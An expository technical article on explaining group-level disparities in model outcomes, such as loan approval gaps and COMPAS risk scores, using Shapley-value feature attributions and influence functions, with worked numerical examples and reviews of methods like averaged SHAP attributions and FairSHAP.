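# Explaining group-level disparities in model outcomes with feature attribution and data influence methods

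## Group disparities, Shapley values and influence functions

A group disparity is a difference between groups of people in a statistic such as a model's loan approval rate or error rate. A protected attribute, such as sex or race, defines the groups. Explaining a disparity is harder than measuring it, which takes little more than counting. Machine learning offers two families of methods for explaining disparities. Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, assigning a number to each input, such as income or age. Data influence methods trace the output back to the model's training examples. Researchers built both to explain single predictions, and Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Unfairness*, still found only a few works that used explanations to study fairness.

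Suppose a bank trains a model on its old loan files and runs it on 200 new applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The model approves 60 people in A and 30 in B. The bank could ask which inputs account for the gap. Income might, or a postcode that works as a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about the protected attribute even if the model never receives that attribute. The bank could also ask which training data account for the gap. Perhaps a batch of old files from one branch led the model to reject a certain kind of applicant more often. Answering one question does not answer the other. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* that a ranking of features can show what a biased model relies on without showing a developer why it came to rely on it.

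### Measuring the gap

Suppose also, unrealistically, that the bank knows how the people it refused would have behaved. It can then fill in this table.

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Refused | 12 | 28 | 16 | 54 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The simplest comparison ignores repayment. The demographic parity difference is the rate of positive predictions in one group minus the rate in the other. With $\hat Y=1$ for an approval, $Y=1$ for someone who would repay and $G$ for the group, it is

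$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)-\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)=\tfrac{60}{100}-\tfrac{30}{100}=0.30.$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to requiring that this number be zero. A bank could comply by approving good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. The requirement also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups. In the table, a perfect predictor would approve 60 people in A and 40 in B, a difference of 0.20.

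Their alternative looks only at people who would repay. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between groups in the true positive rate:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=A)-\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,G=B)=\tfrac{48}{60}-\tfrac{24}{40}=0.20.$$

A perfect predictor scores zero on this measure, but the bank's model does not, because a reliable borrower has an 80% chance of a loan in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

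Predictive parity turns the condition around. It starts from the people the model approved and requires that the same share of them repay in each group:

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,G=A)=\Pr(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,G=B).$$

That share is the positive predictive value (PPV). It is 48/60 in A and 24/30 in B, or 0.80 in both, so the groups do not differ by this measure.

The conflict between these results is arithmetic, and no cleverer model would make it go away. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writes down the identity that ties the quantities together. If $p$ is the share of a group with $Y=1$, and FPR and TPR are its false and true positive rates, then

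$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

If PPV is equal across two groups with different $p$, the two error rates cannot both be equal across them. (The false positive rates in the table are 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, as the identity requires.) The best-known public argument about algorithmic fairness involved this constraint. It concerned COMPAS, a score developed by Northpointe for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova's analysis supports both findings.

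The last metric drops the subtraction. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\min_g \Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g)=\min\left(\tfrac{76}{100},\tfrac{78}{100}\right)=0.76.$$

The worst-served group is A, which gets twice as many loans. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) use this measure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* because a network can be highly accurate on average and still fail on particular groups. They trained against the worst group's loss with strong regularization, which raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks and kept average accuracy high.

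Much of the experimental evidence on explaining such gaps comes from two public datasets. Adult, also known as Census Income, describes people by age, education, marital status, working hours and similar features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026), for example, compares men with women on it. Its income figure is for the household, and Pradhan and colleagues point out that this ties high income to being a married man. The COMPAS data, published by ProPublica, cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received scores in 2013 and 2014, and record whether each reoffended within two years. After the usual filtering, Chouldechova's sample has 3,696 African-American defendants, 51% of whom reoffended, and 2,454 Caucasian defendants, 39% of whom reoffended.

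### Dividing a prediction among features

Most feature attribution for disparities is based on the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. To decide how much of the profit each employee deserves, Shapley's method adds the employees one at a time, records how much the profit rises with each arrival, and averages each employee's contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

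For a model, the players are usually the features. A value function $v$ gives the worth of any subset $S$ of features on its own, for instance the model's score for an applicant when only the features in $S$ are known. With $D$ for the full set of $d$ features, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the subset $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

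This formula is the only one that satisfies four properties. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every subset receive the same attribution. The null player property means that a feature that adds nothing to any subset receives zero. Linearity means that if a game is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Of the four, linearity matters most for groups, because a group average is a weighted sum of individual cases.

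For example, a model might have two yes-or-no features, high income and long employment, and give a score of 0.9 to someone with both, 0.6 for high income alone, 0.3 for long employment alone and 0.2 for neither. To explain why an applicant with neither doesn't score 0.9, it is natural to compare them with a person who has both. Features absent from $S$ take that person's values, so $v(\emptyset)=0.9$. The score is 0.3 if only the applicant's low income is known, 0.6 if only their short employment is known, and 0.2 if both are known.

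Adding income first changes the score by −0.6, and adding employment next changes it by −0.1. If employment is added first, it contributes −0.3 and income contributes −0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.5 for income and −0.2 for employment, which sum to −0.7, the full change in the score from 0.9 to 0.2.

The number of subsets to evaluate grows from four with two features to about a million with twenty, so nearly all practical software estimates Shapley values by sampling or exploits the structure of a particular model type. Chen and colleagues compare 24 such algorithms.

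### What an absent feature is worth

Shapley values depend on the baseline, the reference data that fill in absent features, and the formula does not specify which baseline to use. The worked example used a person with high income and long employment. If the baseline is instead someone with low income and long employment, then for the same model and applicant, income gets an attribution of 0, because the two incomes are the same, and employment gets −0.1.

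The contribution attributed to a protected attribute can depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues take a linear model with gender among its inputs and use all zeros as the baseline. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if the data code men as 0, but contributes −10 if the data code men as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions for everyone. Using the average person as the baseline removes this problem, but the baseline is then an applicant who is half male and half female.

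A common remedy is to replace the single reference person with a whole dataset and average. Which dataset to use then becomes part of the question, since comparing an older man with other older men explains something different from comparing him with everybody. There is a further choice to make, about how the absent features should relate to the known ones. Interventional attribution draws them independently of the known ones:

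$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ holds the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ is a random draw of the rest from the data. Conditional attribution draws them from their distribution given the known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Many papers call the former "marginal" and the latter "observational." Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. Features in data about people rarely are.

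An example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much the results can differ. Adapted to loans, it has a model that uses only income and outputs 1 if income is high and 0 if it is low. The data also contain a postcode, which the model ignores but which is always 1 for high-income applicants and 0 for low-income ones. Half the applicants have a high income and postcode 1, and the task is to explain the model's output for one of them.

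| | Nothing known | Income known | Postcode known | Both known | Income's share | Postcode's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under conditional filling, knowing the postcode reveals the income, so the postcode receives half the credit for a decision even though the model does not use it. The null-player property still holds, because the postcode contributes to the value function.

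Janzing and colleagues regard the conditional result as a mistake, since changing the postcode would never change the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. In one of their tests they trained a logistic regression on loans from the site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. That was almost bound to happen. In a linear model the interventional attribution is

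$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

the coefficient times the applicant's distance from the mean, and this is exactly how much the log odds move when the feature goes to its mean. The experiment illustrates what the quantity means more than it tests it.

Conditional attribution can expose a model's reliance on an attribute through proxies. The same paper describes a linear model of five-year mortality that has no access to body mass index. Conditional attribution still gives body mass index weight because it correlates with waist size and the other inputs. In the same way, it could show that a model depends on sex even after its builders removed sex from the inputs. Interventional attribution would report zero, which is true of the formula but may mislead readers about the outcome. Interventional attribution also runs the model on people who do not exist, such as the high-income applicant with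 a low-income postcode. Conditional attribution avoids them but is much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues note that hardly anyone in a dataset will share a height of exactly 5.879 feet, so there may be nobody to average over. Neither method establishes what would happen if a person's circumstances changed in the world.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

One can measure a training example's effect on a model by deleting the example, retraining and comparing the results, but doing this for each of $n$ examples takes $n$ retrainings. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

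Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ minimize the average loss over the training set. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to a new point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, and because the slope of the total loss must be zero at both the old minimum and the new one, a first-order expansion gives

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta),$$

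where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. In the average, each example has weight $1/n$, so deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The last ingredient is the target function $F(\theta)$, whatever property of the trained model one wants to explain. By the chain rule,

$$\mathcal{I}_F(z)=\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta F(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;F(\hat\theta_{-z})-F(\hat\theta),$$

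with $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$.

The training gradient, on the right, is the pull that $z$ exerts on the parameters, which is weak if the model already fits $z$ well. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. Deleting one example moves the parameters little where many others constrain them. The target gradient, on the left, converts a shift in the parameters into a change in $F$.

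Koh and Liang show that the inverse Hessian, the middle factor, is necessary by training a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appears to help with a test image of a 7, and every training image of a 1 appears to hurt. Many of the harmful images were actually 7s, drawn so differently from the test image that they made it look less like a 7. In a second test, on all ten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified image, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

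An average is a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the loss is half the squared distance, and $F$ is the fitted value itself, which is 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient at the last point is 4 − 10 = −6, so the estimated effect of deleting that point is −6/5 = −1.2. The mean without it is 2.5, so the true effect is −1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is somewhat too small in magnitude, and the shortfall shrinks as the dataset grows.

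Papers use different sign conventions for influence. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to a training example, as does *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), so a positive influence on test loss marks a harmful example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing the example, which flips the sign. From here on, influence means the effect of removal. A positive influence on test loss therefore marks a helpful example, because the loss would rise without it. If $F$ is a positive disparity, a negative influence on $F$ means that removing the example would narrow the gap.

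The derivation requires a loss that has a single minimum and curves strictly upward in every direction, and a model that has reached that minimum. Logistic regression with a little regularization meets these conditions. Neural networks usually do not, as Sindlinger and colleagues stress, because their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions and training tends to stop before convergence.

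In this formula, $F$ can depend on the model's predictions for many people. Pradhan and colleagues use a fairness metric on test data. This takes little computation, since one can calculate $H^{-1}\nabla F$ once for the whole metric and then take its dot product with each training gradient. However, an approval rate counts yes-or-no decisions, so it stays flat under tiny parameter changes and then jumps. Because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, practitioners replace it with a differentiable surrogate, such as the average predicted probability.

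Explaining a disparity also usually involves more than one training example. The relevant quantity is then the leave-group-out effect, which is the actual change in $F$ after retraining without a set of examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) calls this the leave-T-out effect. Summing the influences of the individual examples gives an estimate, but it can be far off when the set is large or its examples are closely related.

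### Four forms of set-level quantity

How easily either method carries over from one person to a group depends on the algebraic form of the metric.

The easiest metrics to handle are plain averages over a fixed set of people, such as a group's approval rate, accuracy or mean loss. The demographic parity difference is one plain average minus another. Linearity therefore applies directly, as does the rule that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the bank approves ten more people in either group of 100, that group's approval rate rises by 0.10, regardless of the bank's other decisions.

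Other metrics average over a subset that depends on the label or on the prediction. The true positive rate averages over only the people who would repay. Their labels do not change when the model does, so the subset is fixed and the rate behaves like a plain average. The positive predictive value averages over only the people whom the model approved. That subset changes with the model, so the contribution of each decision depends on the decisions already made. Suppose the ten extra approvals include seven people who would repay. In B, the positive predictive value drops from 24/30 to 31/40, a loss of 0.025. In A, the same ten people would lower it from 48/60 to 55/70, a loss of about 0.014.

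Ratios generally have this difficulty because the model can change the numerator and the denominator at once. Under one legal rule of thumb, a ratio of approval rates below 0.8 is suspect, and the bank's ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. Raising B's rate by 0.10 increases the ratio by about 0.17, and lowering A's rate by 0.10 increases it by 0.10. Doing both increases it by 0.30, more than the sum of the two separate effects. The demographic parity difference, by contrast, shrinks by exactly 0.10 with each change.

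Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of the group with the highest error rate, so it involves a maximum over groups. Correcting three of the wrong decisions in A raises A's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.79, but worst-group accuracy rises only to 0.78, because B is now the worst-served group. While A is still the worst-served group, corrections in B don't change the metric, and a feature or training example that matters only for B gets an influence of zero.

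## Averaging individual feature attributions within each group

When a disparity is a difference between two plain averages, existing theory is enough to explain it. The bank can compute Shapley values for every applicant, average them within each group, and subtract one group's averages from the other's. Scott Lundberg, a co-author of SHAP, a popular software library for Shapley attributions, proposed this in a 2020 workshop paper. SHAP now includes a function that plots the result.

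The differences add up to the gap. For an applicant with features $x$, efficiency gives

$$\sum_i\phi_i(x)=f(x)-v(\emptyset),$$

where $v(\emptyset)$ is the mean output over the baseline. Let $\Delta_i$ be the mean of $\phi_i$ in group A minus its mean in group B. Then

$$\sum_i\Delta_i=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A]-v(\emptyset)\bigr)-\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid B]-v(\emptyset)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid A]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid B].$$

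The baseline term cancels only because both groups share it. If the bank compared A's applicants with other people in A, and B's with other people in B, the average attributions would sum to zero in each group and explain none of the gap.

Suppose the bank's score is 0.2 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × repayment history, with both inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean income is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and mean repayment history is 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B. The groups are the same size, so the population means are 0.5 for income and 0.55 for repayment history. In a linear model, a feature's average attribution in a group is its coefficient times the difference between the group's mean and the population mean.

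| | Income | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.05 | 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.55) = −0.015 | +0.035 |
| Group B | 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.05 | 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.55) = +0.015 | −0.035 |
| Difference | +0.10 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The mean scores are 0.65 and 0.58, so the contributions correctly add up to the gap of 0.07. Income contributes more than the whole gap because B's better average history offsets part of income's effect, so it is safer to report contributions in score units than as percentages of the gap.

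The subtraction also discards information, because two different cases can have the same $\Delta_i$. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues point out that income might raise approvals in both groups, but more in one. Reducing its role would then narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. If a feature helps one group and hurts the other, reducing its role helps the group that was behind. Telling the two cases apart requires a defensible baseline. In the table, income helps A and hurts B, but against a baseline income of 0.3 it would help A by 0.15 and B by 0.05.

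### A value function for the gap

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, start from the disparity instead. They multiply each person's output by a signed group weight, $w_A=1/\Pr(G=A)$ for members of A and $w_B=-1/\Pr(G=B)$ for members of B. For a person with features $x$ in group $g$, the value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_g\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

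They compute Shapley values from this and average them over everybody, both groups together.

The weight depends on the person's actual group. It stays fixed even if the protected attribute is one of the model's inputs and the calculation fills it in with someone else's value. So $w_g$ comes out of the expectation, and $v$ is just the ordinary interventional value function times a constant. By linearity, the person's attributions are $w_g\,\phi_i(x)$. Averaging over the population gives

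$$\mathbb{E}[w_G\,\phi_i(X)]=\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(A)}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)\mid A]-\frac{\Pr(B)}{\Pr(B)}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)\mid B]=\Delta_i.$$

The two methods therefore produce identical numbers when they use the same baseline and interventional filling. Begley and colleagues' rule that the attributions add up to the gap in mean output is the one proved above. They consider conditional filling more natural, and the methods still agree if both use it, because the weight factors out in the same way.

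Starting from a value function makes it easier to see which other metrics fit this approach. For the equal opportunity difference, the average covers only people who would repay, and the weights use each group's share of those people. Begley and colleagues also cover conditional demographic parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike on chosen features. They don't cover predictive parity, which averages over whichever people the model approves.

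Their experiments pair these attributions with a second set that divides the model's accuracy among the features. In a small neural network trained on Adult, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and also contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. A developer thinking of dropping it can weigh its contribution to accuracy against its contribution to the gap. The sum of the attributions is harder to manipulate than the individual values. When the researchers retrained the network to ignore sex, the attribution moved to marital status and relationship, and the gap barely changed.

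### A simulated lender

The faults in real data are rarely known, so SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial with runnable code, applies Lundberg's subtraction to an invented lender whose faults are known. The code generates 10,000 applicants, about half of them women, and gives each one four hidden qualities: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. Applicants default if the product of their four qualities is in the lowest 40%. The model does not receive these qualities. It uses job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments to predict the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. True defaults are independent of sex, so a significant gap between women and men indicates a fault in the data or the model.

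| Scenario | Fault | Women's predicted risk relative to men's | Where the attributions place the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | About equal | Nowhere |
| B | Women's reported income is too low | Higher | Reported income |
| C | Records omit some of women's late payments | Lower | Late payments |
| D | Training labels omit some of women's defaults | About equal | Nowhere |
| E | Same as D, with a purchase score that correlates with sex | Lower | Purchase score |
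| F | Same as E, and women's job histories are too short | About equal | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |
| G | Same as F, with sex as an input | Lower | Sex and job history, in opposite directions |

In scenario B, the code subtracts a random amount of up to 30,000 from each woman's reported income, and the decomposition correctly identifies income as the source of the disparity. The tutorial is clear that the decomposition would also identify income if women really did earn less. The two situations call for different remedies. A lender can correct a measurement error, but if incomes really differ, it must decide how to treat a real difference in risk. The code has a setting for real income differences, but none of the seven scenarios uses it.

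Scenarios D and E have biased labels, with a default rate of 40% for men and 30% for women. In D the bias has no visible effect, because none of the four features carries information about sex and the model therefore cannot reproduce it. In E the model also receives a "brand X purchase score", which is a noisy copy of the applicant's sex. The model can now reproduce the bias, and the whole gap is attributed to the purchase score. An analyst who looked for a measurement error in that score would find none, because the score was measured correctly.

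In F, two faults offset each other, so the overall gap is close to zero even though the attributions show two large contributions of opposite sign. The faults still harm individuals. For example, a woman who has never shopped at brand X gets a worse credit score than she should because of the job history error.

Scenario G gives the model the applicant's sex as a diagnostic test. The contribution of the purchase score moves to sex, while the contribution of job history stays where it was. The tutorial concludes that biased labels caused the part that moved and a biased feature caused the part that stayed. This inference relies on the simulation's assumption that women and men default equally often. If women really defaulted less often for reasons the other inputs missed, sex's contribution would reflect that difference too, even with perfect labels.

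The model is also about as easy to explain as a nonlinear model can be. It consists of 500 XGBoost decision trees, each of which splits on a single feature. The log-odds are therefore a sum of one-feature functions, $\sum_i h_i(x_i)$, and under interventional filling $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the group means of $h_i$, whatever the baseline. The simulation is good evidence that the subtraction can locate a fault in an additive model, but it does not test how well the method handles interactions between features.

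### Average scores and actual decisions

Averaged attributions explain the gap in mean score between groups, but applicants care about decisions. Suppose two applicants in group A score 0.4 and 0.6, and two in group B both score 0.49, so the means are 0.50 and 0.49. If the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more, it approves 50% of A and 0% of B. Attributions of the score can only divide the 0.01 gap in means among the features, which leaves the 50-point gap in approval rates unexplained. The score gap can also be large when approval rates are equal. If everyone in A scores 0.9 and everyone in B scores 0.6, the means differ by 0.30, but the bank approves everyone.

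Begley and colleagues specify that their attributions add up to the demographic parity difference of a model that approves each person at random, with a probability equal to their score. Such a model would approve someone with a score of 0.49 in 49% of cases, but few lenders make decisions this way.

Equal means also don't guarantee demographic parity in its strict sense, which requires the output to be statistically independent of the group. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that Lundberg's comparison is limited to means. Two groups can have the same mean but different spreads, which a variance-based definition would detect. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that equal mean attributions are neither sufficient nor necessary for parity. They aren't sufficient because the underlying distributions can differ, and they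 aren't necessary because unequal contributions can cancel out.

The choice of scale matters even before anyone sets a threshold. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example in which a drop in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Near even odds, a drop of the same size would lower the probability by more than 30 percentage points. One also cannot average first and convert later, because the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average log-odds, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains.

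Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities can reverse the sign of the gap between groups. Suppose group A has two applicants with log-odds of approval of 4 and −1, and group B has two applicants who both have log-odds of 1. A has the higher mean log-odds, 1.5 to 1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98 and 0.27 in A and 0.73 for each applicant in B, so B's mean probability is higher by about 0.11. At a threshold of 0.5, B's approval rate is also higher, 100% to 50%. A correct attribution of the log-odds gap would therefore explain an advantage that A doesn't have in actual approvals.

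Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derive individual attributions for logistic and similar models with two independent, normally distributed features. For an applicant who is exactly average on both features, the log-odds attributions are zero. But if that applicant is more likely than not to be approved, both features have positive attributions for the probability and for the decision. This is because learning that a feature has its average value reduces uncertainty, and on the upper, flattening part of the probability curve, less uncertainty means a higher average probability. Which feature matters most can also depend on whether the log-odds, the probability, or the decision is being explained.

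A bank that wants to explain its approval gap can attribute the decision itself, coded as 1 or 0. The proof from efficiency holds for any output, so the contributions then add up to the full 50 points in the threshold example. However, Kumar and Chandran show that decision attributions jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. If the score also sets the interest rate, it may be better to explain the probability.

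Bowen and Ungar (2020), in *Generalized SHAP*, also work with decisions but do not average individual attributions. Their classifier, trained on COMPAS data, predicted that 65% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants would reoffend. They attributed this 63% relative difference to the model's features and found that prior convictions, age and race contributed most. Because a relative difference is a ratio, they recalculated it for the whole dataset with different features filled in.

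### The whole population or the other group as baseline

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) treats every attribution as a contrast between a person and some reference people, and recommends choosing those people to fit the question. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), age and sex dominated a 74-year-old man's predicted mortality when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer mattered and physical activity mattered much more.

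Two obvious baselines for a group disparity are the whole applicant population and the other group. If group B is the baseline, there is no need to subtract one group's average attributions from the other's. The attributions for each applicant in A sum to that applicant's output minus B's mean output, so the average attributions of the features over A sum to the gap in mean output between the groups.

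For a single applicant the two baselines can give quite different answers. For the gap they give the same one, provided that A and B together make up the population and the filling is interventional. To see why, let $\phi_i(x,r)$ be the attribution when a single reference person $r$ supplies the absent features. Interventional attribution is an average of these one-to-one comparisons. Changing $r$ into $x$ one feature at a time passes through a series of intermediate profiles, and changing $x$ back into $r$ in the reverse order passes through the same profiles with every step negated. Averaged over all orders,

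$$\phi_i(x,r)=-\phi_i(r,x).$$

Comparisons within a group therefore cancel in pairs. Let $D_i$ be the average attribution to feature $i$ over all comparisons of a person in A with a reference person in B, and let $p$ be A's share of the population. With a whole-population baseline, the average attribution to feature $i$ is $(1-p)D_i$ in group A and $-pD_i$ in group B. The difference is $D_i$, the same as with the other-group baseline.

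Baselines from outside the two groups have no such guarantee. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with both a high income and a clean history, and 0 for everyone else. Everyone in A has both, while everyone in B has a low income and half of them have a clean history. The gap is 1, and both natural baselines assign 0.75 of it to income and 0.25 to history. If the reference is instead one person with a high income and a poor history, income gets 0.25 and history gets 0.75. The ranking reverses even though the model and the applicants are the same. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and here an arbitrary one would lead the bank to focus on the wrong feature.

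The equivalence doesn't hold for conditional filling. If sex is an input, the other-group baseline may not be defined, because no women in the data share a man's recorded sex. A whole-population baseline is still defined, but it gives credit to features the model doesn't use, like the postcode in the earlier example. Merrick and Taly's example is a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. Men make up 90% of applicants, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, sex and lifting get equal credit. After averaging over the groups, lifting gets much less credit, with 0.94 of the gap going to sex and 0.06 to lifting. The interventional values are 1 and 0.

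### Editing training data with matched comparisons

A further option is to compare each person with someone similar in the other group. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, a paper for the 2026 AISTATS conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, does this to decide which training values to change. The procedure first trains a model, then matches each person in the training data with the nearest person in the other group who has the same label. The quantity it attributes is discriminative risk, the amount by which the model's output changes when only the protected attribute flips:

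$$\bigl|f(\check x,A)-f(\check x,B)\bigr|,$$

where $\check x$ holds the other features. Absent features take the matched person's values. Wherever a feature's Shapley value is at least 0.05, the procedure overwrites that feature with the match's value. It does this for both groups and trains a new model on the edited data.

Bian's guarantee is that a person's discriminative risk falls by the sum of the Shapley values of the replaced features, up to a residual for interactions. This equation alone is not very informative, because Bian defines the residual as whatever makes it true. The more informative result is a separate bound, under which the residual shrinks with the square of the distance between the matched people. That bound assumes a smooth function, but the main experiments use XGBoost, whose output changes in steps. The matches also aren't very close, with an average distance on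 Adult of 1.56, compared with 3.98 for random pairs. Finally, the guarantee applies to the original model on the edited rows, while the results come from a retrained model on new people.

Discriminative risk is also different from the gap between groups. Bian proves that the difference in mean scores is at most the discriminative risk plus the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how differently the other features are distributed in the two groups. When that distance is large, a model can have a wide gap even with no discriminative risk. In the experiments on the Adult dataset, one of the competing methods cut discriminative risk to zero but left the demographic parity difference at 0.182, against 0.181 with no intervention.

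FairSHAP did reduce the gap on the test data, as these demographic parity differences between the sexes show:

| Dataset | No intervention | Sex removed from inputs | FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.156 |
| COMPAS | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| German Credit | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| Default Credit | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 |

The result on Adult is the most convincing. Editing about 0.1% of the training data also reduced the equal opportunity difference from 0.074 to 0.039, and accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.9%. On COMPAS and Default Credit, removing sex as a feature did better. On German Credit, the improvement is smaller than the variation between test folds, and the gap in positive predictive value grew from 0.134 to 0.185.

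Bian also tested whether the Shapley values contributed to the improvement by making a similar number of replacements from matched people, but choosing them at random. On Adult, random replacement left the demographic parity difference at 0.182, so the gain there depended on the attributions and not just on the matching.

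## Attributing a group metric directly to features

Averaging individual attributions explains a gap between two plain averages. For other metrics, the bank can use the metric itself as the game's payoff. The players are still the features, but $v(S)$ is a single number for the whole dataset, such as the disparity, error rate or average loss when only the features in $S$ are available. Shapley's formula applies unchanged, and the attributions add up to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, the metric with all features minus the metric with none.

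Attributing the metric directly gives the same $\Delta_i$ as before if the metric is the difference in mean scores and the bank fills in absent features from a common baseline. In that case, the payoff is a weighted sum of the games for individual applicants, and Shapley values are linear in the payoff. The results can differ if the metric is not a plain average or if the bank withholds features in another way.

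### Filling in features or retraining without them

Filling in keeps the trained model fixed and feeds it substitute values for the absent features. The alternative is to train a new model on only the features in $S$. In *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the quality of predictions by classifiers*, Pelegrina and Siraj (2024) retrain on every subset to explain a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With no features, the AUC is 0.5, the value for random guessing.

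The two approaches can disagree about the same gap. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B have a high income, the bank's model approves exactly those people, and postcode again matches income perfectly. The gap in approval rates is 0.30. Under interventional filling, the gap appears only when the model is given income, so income gets 0.30 and postcode gets 0. Under retraining, a model trained only on postcode learns to make the same decisions. The gap is then 0.30 with either feature or both, so each gets 0.15.

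Filling in suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs a deployed model uses to produce its gap. Retraining is more useful to a developer deciding what data to give the next model, because it accounts for that model's ability to find substitutes for missing features. It is less informative about the deployed model, which is only one of the many models in the game.

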